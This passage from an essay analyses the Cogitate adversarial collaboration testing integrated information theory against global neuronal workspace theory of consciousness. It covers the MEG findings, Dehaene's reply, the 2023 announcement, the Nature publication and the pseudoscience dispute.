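MEG did not confirm the electrode result. Gamma power in the posterior cortex rose early but did not last, perhaps because the signal was too weak, and the similarity analysis supported neither theory. Alpha power in the later windows followed the sustained pattern throughout the posterior cortex, but in most areas it was the same for every category. IIT's proponents had predicted activity specific to the content. The pass therefore depends mainly on data from a few electrodes, and no new sample has confirmed the result.

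Dehaene objects that the posterior result is not evidence for IIT. Visual neurons respond selectively even when people are not paying attention or are under general anaesthesia, so any physiologist would expect some of them to stay active while an image is present. GNWT's proponents expect the same activity and regard it as unconscious. Dehaene is right that the result does little to favour IIT over GNWT, but the test was still worth running because the absence of this activity would have counted heavily against IIT.

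### Dehaene's reply on the missing response

In his reply in the supplement to Ferrante and colleagues, Dehaene counts the prefrontal activity at onset as a success. It lasted about 0.2 seconds, carried information about the image's category, and occurred regardless of the image's duration or relevance to the task. He calls the absence of an offset response "challenging" but thinks the participants may never have consciously attended to the image's disappearance, which gave them no information and did not matter for the task.

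He also questions whether participants were conscious of each image for its full duration. People can fail to see a visible object when their attention is elsewhere, and they can become aware of a stimulus some time after it appears. Because participants remembered the images later, Dehaene thinks they probably became aware of each one briefly, then moved on to other thoughts without waiting for it to disappear. A short burst of prefrontal activity would then match a short experience. He doubts that they kept their minds on each image until it disappeared throughout such a long experiment.

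Other defences of GNWT give less attention to the offset. *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’* lists ignition after onset among the confirmed predictions but includes nothing about ignition at offset. It also gives the predicted window as 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, much wider than the 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in the protocol.

Dehaene was more direct in *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, a lecture at the Collège de France in February 2026. He wrote in his slides that the offset response was the prediction that "did not work", and that it was never a core prediction of GNWT because it depends on where a person's attention is.

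### What the protocol committed GNWT to

Dehaene's condition about attention predates the results. In the theoretical part of the protocol, Melloni and colleagues wrote that a brief ignition "is also expected" at offset "if this offset is consciously detected". In the analysis plan, they were more cautious, predicting ignition after onset "and possibly also during stimulus offset".

But elsewhere in the same protocol, the prediction has no such condition. The summary of hypotheses states that GNWT predicts transient activity "at stimulus onset and offset". The analysis plan predicts that prefrontal activity will be highest after both events and that the two bursts will share content. Under the preregistered criteria, GNWT would face a challenge if the onset and offset activity did not appear.

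A prediction that something will "possibly" happen is a poor basis for a pass-or-fail test, because it is compatible with the thing not happening. The consortium should have settled the wording before collecting data. But Dehaene accepted a test in which the missing response would count against his theory, so the result is a failed prediction, even if he can fairly argue that it leaves the core of GNWT intact.

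His reply is also hard to reconcile with the protocol, which assumed that participants would experience each image for as long as it was on the screen. He now calls that assumption naive. But the protocol also allowed for other thoughts to enter the workspace while an image stayed the same, so his explanation that participants' minds wandered has some basis in what the group agreed.

In the consortium's description of GNWT, a person can go on seeing the face while the workspace is quiet, until the next update. According to Dehaene's reply, the person has probably stopped being conscious of the face by then. This would explain the missing offset response, but it would also mean that the experiment did not test how GNWT accounts for a lasting experience, because the experience did not last.

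### Did participants notice the images disappear?

Ferrante and colleagues answer that poor sensitivity is unlikely to explain the result, because the same images produced strong onset responses in the PFC and visual areas responded clearly at offset. They also argue that participants' experience obviously changed when a blank screen replaced the image, so the workspace should have represented that change somehow.

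This answers the worry about weak signals better than the worry about attention. A response in visual cortex shows that the brain registered the disappearance, but according to GNWT, that can happen without consciousness. Nobody asked the participants whether they had noticed it. The prefrontal offset response was also missing in blocks where the images were relevant, but this only partly answers the worry about attention, because participants had to identify those images but still had no reason to care when they vanished.

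Dehaene cannot use the missing ignition as evidence that participants failed to notice the offset, because then no result could count against the prediction. He needs a separate measure of when people are conscious of the image.

He has since worked on one with Lepauvre, Micha Engeser and Melloni. When two tasks come close together, people are often slow on the second, a delay known as the psychological refractory period. GNWT's proponents explain this delay by saying the workspace can handle only one thing at a time. If an image occupies the workspace, it should therefore slow the response to a sound played at the same moment, even if the image requires no response.

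*Discrete episodes of conscious access revealed by the psychological refractory period* (2026), which appears to report the same work, describes two such experiments. Participants responded to sounds timed to the appearance or disappearance of images. An image's appearance reliably slowed their responses, even when the image was irrelevant to the task, and relevant images slowed them for longer. Its disappearance had a much weaker and less consistent effect, which depended on how long the image had lasted. In a new analysis of the electrode recordings, prefrontal decoding changed in a similar way. Dehaene suggests that the small offset effect may come from participants' expectations rather than a busy workspace.

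These experiments support his claim that the offset barely engaged the workspace. They are less convincing as a measure of how long people saw the images, because they rely on GNWT's assumption that people are conscious of something only while it occupies this bottleneck. A proponent of IIT could reply that the delay shows when a person is busy processing an image, and that the person may still see it afterwards.

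Dehaene suggests that a better test would have the object slide behind a screen, which would give participants more reason to notice its disappearance. If they reported noticing the disappearance and the PFC still did not respond, inattention could no longer explain the result.

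## How the results were announced and what each side made of them

Ferrante and colleagues write on the project's website that the theories' proponents saw the full results at a consortium meeting in Paris before the public announcement. That announcement came on 23 June 2023 in New York, at the annual meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness (ASSC).

### The evening in New York

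More than 800 people filled an auditorium in Greenwich Village, according to The New York Times (2023). After rock music and a rap about consciousness, Melloni presented the results. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) describes a chart on a giant screen, with red and green highlights showing how each theory did on each of the three predictions. Both theories did well on decoding, but IIT did better on orientation. IIT also did better on how a percept lasts, while GNWT did better on connections between areas. IIT finished with more green than GNWT, and the audience reacted as if IIT had won.

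Counting green marks was a poor way to compare the theories. Decoding was a critical test for GNWT but not for IIT, so success on it did little to support IIT. GNWT did better on connections because of a measure the consortium added later.

Neither side conceded. Boly said the results supported IIT's claim that the posterior cortex is sufficient for consciousness. Dehaene said the most interesting question was whether images irrelevant to the task would ignite the front of the brain, and that the answer was yes. He joked that he was following the advice of Kahneman, who had mentored the project's leaders. Kahneman had warned them that adversaries rarely change their minds and that their IQ seems to jump by 15 points when they have to explain an inconvenient result. When the moderator asked Melloni for her view, she said she came from a family of divorced parents, "and you love them both".

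Science's *'Adversarial' search for neural basis of consciousness yields first results* (2023) reported that three neutral judges had given a "qualified victory" to the view that consciousness arises at the back of the brain. The project leaders insisted that nobody had won. Megan Peters, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Irvine, objected to coverage that treated the study as a two-way contest, although the organisers had set it up much like that.

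### What Koch and Chalmers had bet on

Koch and the philosopher David Chalmers settled a 1998 bet the same evening. After a day at an ASSC conference in Bremen, Koch had bet Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find the neural correlate of consciousness within 25 years, while Chalmers thought it would take longer. A neural correlate is, roughly, the smallest set of brain events that is enough for a particular experience.

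By 2017 neither man could remember the exact terms of the bet. The journalist Per Snaprud explained in New Scientist (2018) that he had interviewed Chalmers the morning after they made it and still had the cassette. On the tape, Chalmers describes the target as "a small set of neurons characterised by a small list of intrinsic properties", probably fewer than ten. An intrinsic property could be a neuron's firing pattern or the genes active in it.

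These terms suited the ideas of the 1990s, when Koch and Francis Crick were looking for special neurons, but they don't suit either theory that Cogitate tested. In 2018 Koch proposed the posterior hot zone as his candidate, with the connections between its neurons as the intrinsic property. Chalmers replied that phi is a property of a network and not of particular neurons, and it was unclear whether the hot zone counted as a small set. GNWT's workspace stretches across several regions, so it would have had the same problem. Even if the experiment had fully supported one theory, Koch might not have won the bet.

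Koch conceded the bet because researchers still disagreed about where the neural correlates of consciousness are and when they are active, as he explained in WYSO's *A 25 year-old bet on human consciousness gets settled* (2023). His concession was therefore not a defeat for IIT, the theory he supports. Chalmers added that the bet never covered what he calls the hard problem, the question of why brain processes produce any experience at all. On stage, Koch handed over the wine and proposed a new double-or-nothing bet for 2048, which Chalmers accepted.

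### From the preprint to *Nature*

The consortium posted its manuscript online and submitted it to *Nature* in June 2023. *Nature* published the paper on 30 April 2025, after several rounds of revision, and the reviews are public.

The main findings in the abstract stayed the same, but the wording became more careful. In the first version, *An adversarial collaboration to critically evaluate theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2023) wrote that the results "confirm some predictions" of the two theories. In *Nature* they wrote that the results "align with" some of them, which is a better description because other theories make several of the same predictions. They also dropped a sentence from the abstract about how hard it is to change people's minds.

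During the review, the consortium found six further deviations from its preregistration or inconsistencies within it. Most were minor, such as wrong participant numbers. One concerned orientation, the feature that was most problematic for GNWT in the decoding test. Parts of the preregistration listed two orientations, front and side, while the analysis separated front, left and right. The consortium had put the three orientations into the decoding plan before it analysed the reserved data, so it did not change the test after seeing the result.

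One reviewer was Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist who has developed a rival theory of consciousness. According to The New York Times (2025), he delivered a negative review in July 2023 and posted it online in August. He complained that the consortium had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. The consortium's history of its lists of brain regions answers part of this complaint, although the proponents settled the final lists late.

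Lau had attended the project's 2018 workshop in Seattle as a proponent of higher-order theories, which explain consciousness through the brain's representations of its own states. The group never found predictions that would distinguish those theories from GNWT, so it left higher-order theories for another collaboration.

### How the consortium weighed the results

Before the main analysis, the consortium weighted each prediction by how central it was to the theory and how well each recording method could test it. It did not turn the weights into numbers or add them up. It also decided to count failed predictions more heavily than successful ones. Ferrante and colleagues give a good reason for this in the supplement: other theories share the successful predictions, so these cannot support IIT or GNWT in particular.

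The consortium cites the philosopher Imre Lakatos for its general approach. In his account, a theory can survive a failed prediction if its supporters revise the details. But if predictions keep failing and the revisions only accommodate the failures, the research programme is degenerating and scientists will eventually abandon it. The consortium adds that revisions have a drawback, because the proponents had theoretical reasons for the details they give up.

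Lakatos supports only part of this approach. He thought that every theory has many failures, and he judged a research programme mainly by whether it predicted surprising new facts that turned out to be true. By that standard, successes also matter if they were unexpected. The best candidate is the brief prefrontal response to images that participants had no reason to look for. Dehaene points out that his theory predicted this response and IIT did not. But he also cites earlier studies with similar findings, so the result was not entirely new.

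Dehaene told Quanta Magazine that the tests were easier for IIT than for GNWT. This is true of decoding, where a failed prediction would have done IIT little harm. But the test of how a percept lasts was harder for IIT, because only its proponents had to show information about the image as well as activity.

Ferrante and colleagues decline to give a verdict and ask readers to weigh the evidence themselves. They also call for a formal method of combining results from different predictions and recording techniques. Without one, readers can accept all the paper's results and still disagree about which theory did better.

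### Two readings of the same results

The *Nature* paper includes each side's interpretation of the results. The table compares the IIT statement by Boly, Koch and Tononi with Dehaene's statement for GNWT.

| | IIT | GNWT |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reading | The posterior cortex is sufficient for consciousness. The PFC and global broadcasting are not necessary. | The PFC ignites briefly and carries content, even when an image is irrelevant to the task. |
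| Main failure admitted | No lasting synchrony between visual areas | No prefrontal response when the image disappears |
| Explanation offered | Too few electrodes, or the wrong frequency band | Participants may not have attended to the disappearance |
| Preregistered result left out | The PFC carried the category of faces and objects across tasks. | The agreed measure of synchrony with the PFC did not support the theory. |

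The IIT interpretation of the results goes well beyond the data. Every participant had a working prefrontal cortex, so the experiment could not show that the posterior cortex is sufficient for consciousness without it.

Boly, Koch and Tononi are also selective about decoding. They mention that classifiers failed to separate faces from objects across tasks in the prefrontal electrodes when the analysis averaged several trials, but not that the main analysis succeeded.

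The IIT proponents draw further support from a preregistered but non-critical fMRI analysis of areas that respond to images whether or not the images are relevant to the task. In the prefrontal cortex, it found only a few areas where activity rose and many where it fell. The proponents take this as a sign that experience changes through local activity and not through a brain-wide broadcast. But the consortium designed the analysis to count consistent falls in activity as possible correlates of consciousness too, so the falls do not rule out the prefrontal cortex. The consortium also warned that the analysis could include areas that play no part in consciousness and miss some that do.

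Dehaene's reading stays closer to what the study measured, but he too leaves out an unfavorable result. He cites a brief rise in connectivity between the PFC and the category areas without saying that it comes from the measure added after the preregistered one had failed. He also writes that the results support earlier evidence of "a detailed code" for visual content in the PFC, but the study found information about category there and almost none about finer details. Coarse methods might explain the gap, as he argues, but the result still doesn't support a detailed code.

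### The pseudoscience letter

In September 2023, three months after the New York event, Lau and 123 other experts published an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that had presented IIT as a leading theory with experimental support, and wrote that researchers have a duty to protect the public from misinformation. In their view, the Cogitate experiment had not tested what is fundamental to IIT. They also objected to the theory's implication that any system that integrates information is conscious, which might make even plants conscious to some degree.

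In March 2025, the critics set out their case in more detail in *Nature Neuroscience*. Tononi and his colleagues replied in the journal that the original letter "had much fervor and little fact", and that the new commentary was an attempt at damage control with a veneer of philosophy of science. In Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who also wrote with Àlex Gómez-Marín about the dispute, considers the charge of pseudoscience unwarranted but also finds fault with IIT's defence.

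The critics are right that the experiment provides no evidence for IIT's mathematics, and anyone who took the green marks for such evidence was mistaken. But the experiment also provides no evidence for GNWT's computational core, and the critics did not call GNWT pseudoscience in their letter. Strange implications are a reason to doubt a theory, but they do not by themselves make it unscientific. The charge of pseudoscience is also hard to reconcile with how IIT's proponents behaved. They agreed in writing to a result that would count against them and acknowledged it when it came, even though they doubt the recordings.

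### Do the predictions test the theories?

The letter's more lasting objection, which applies to both theories, is that a failed prediction is weak evidence against a theory if the prediction does not follow from the theory's core. IIT's proponents, for example, reach their prediction of synchrony in several steps. They reason from the properties of experience to high integrated information, then to the wiring of the posterior cortex, and then to synchrony, which they call "likely", in a frequency band they now think may be the wrong one. A mistake at any of the later steps would produce the failed prediction even if the starting point were correct.

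Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. An experiment always tests a theory together with other assumptions, so the theory's supporters can blame a failed prediction on one of those assumptions. Seth regrets that the predictions did not test the core of either theory, but he thinks this was necessary to make the two comparable.

Joel Snyder, a psychologist who signed the letter, told The New York Times that other theories could have generated the same predictions. This is a good reason to discount the successes, as the consortium does, but a much weaker reason to excuse the failures, because a failed prediction is a problem for every theory that makes it. The most serious failures also involved predictions about synchrony and timing, which Ferrante and colleagues consider more distinctive than those about decoding.

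Olivia Carter, a former president of the ASSC, worries that the theories may not be rivals. She thinks IIT is about the content of experience, while GNWT is more about working memory and attention. Dehaene would not accept this division. He regards thinking as a core part of consciousness and told Quanta Magazine that he does not believe in "purified consciousness".

### Consciousness or stimulus processing?

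Because every image was clearly visible, critics can argue that the experiment measured how the brain processes a stimulus rather than how it becomes conscious of one. Ferrante and colleagues reply that they set out to challenge the two theories rather than to find the neural correlates of consciousness, and that failing to find a mechanism a theory predicts challenges that theory even if the experiment included no unseen images.

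This defends the study's evidence against each theory, but not the evidence each side claims for its own. Dehaene raises the objection against the lasting posterior activity cited for IIT, but it also applies to the prefrontal response at onset that he cites for global neuronal workspace theory. He has to rely on other experiments to show that this response reflects conscious perception.

### Can a theory simply move?

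Proponents could keep either theory by giving up its claim about where in the brain consciousness arises. IIT's proponents already allow for this to some extent, since they now write that any part of the PFC with grid-like wiring and dense links to posterior areas may belong to the substrate of consciousness. GNWT's proponents could likewise rely more on the parts of the workspace outside the PFC.

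Such changes are legitimate if they lead to new predictions that could fail. Both sides have offered some so far. IIT's proponents predict synchrony in denser recordings, and GNWT's predict a prefrontal response when a stimulus disappears more noticeably. If these predictions also fail and the proponents add more explanations, the theories will look much worse. Lau doubts that this pressure works, and told The New York Times in 2025 that the challenges did not seem to have affected the theories at all. Seth expects the proponents to hold on to their views, but thinks other researchers may change theirs.

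### The tests still to come

In the consortium's second experiment, participants play a video game while faces and objects appear on the screen. Shortly after an image appears, the game stops and they report whether they saw it. Some images go unnoticed, unlike in the first experiment, which is why Dehaene preferred this design from the start.

If the prefrontal response occurs only when people notice the image, his reading of the first experiment becomes much stronger. An equally strong response to unnoticed images would undermine it. Lasting posterior activity for unnoticed images would support his view that such activity can be unconscious, but it would not refute IIT outright, because the theory's proponents hold that posterior areas can be active without the integration that consciousness requires. The design also revives an old problem, because a difference in prefrontal activity could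 reflect the report rather than the experience.

In 2023 the researchers expected results the following year. They have since published separate preregistrations for the fMRI and MEG parts, and in the *Nature* paper they left the results for a future article.

A separate adversarial collaboration is adapting the first experiment for monkeys and mice, and its protocol came out in February 2026. The researchers plan to record from single neurons and to interfere with brain activity directly, so they could check whether prefrontal neurons carry details that the human recordings missed and whether perception depends on the areas in question. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to establish what an animal experiences, that the probes cover little of the brain, and that long training may change how the animal performs the task.

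Other researchers can also reanalyse the human data, which the consortium has released in full. Dehaene's work on the psychological refractory period already includes a new analysis of the electrode recordings. Reanalysis can test explanations that nobody considered in advance, but it cannot add electrodes to V1 and V2. Anyone who chooses a new method now also already knows the results of the first analyses.
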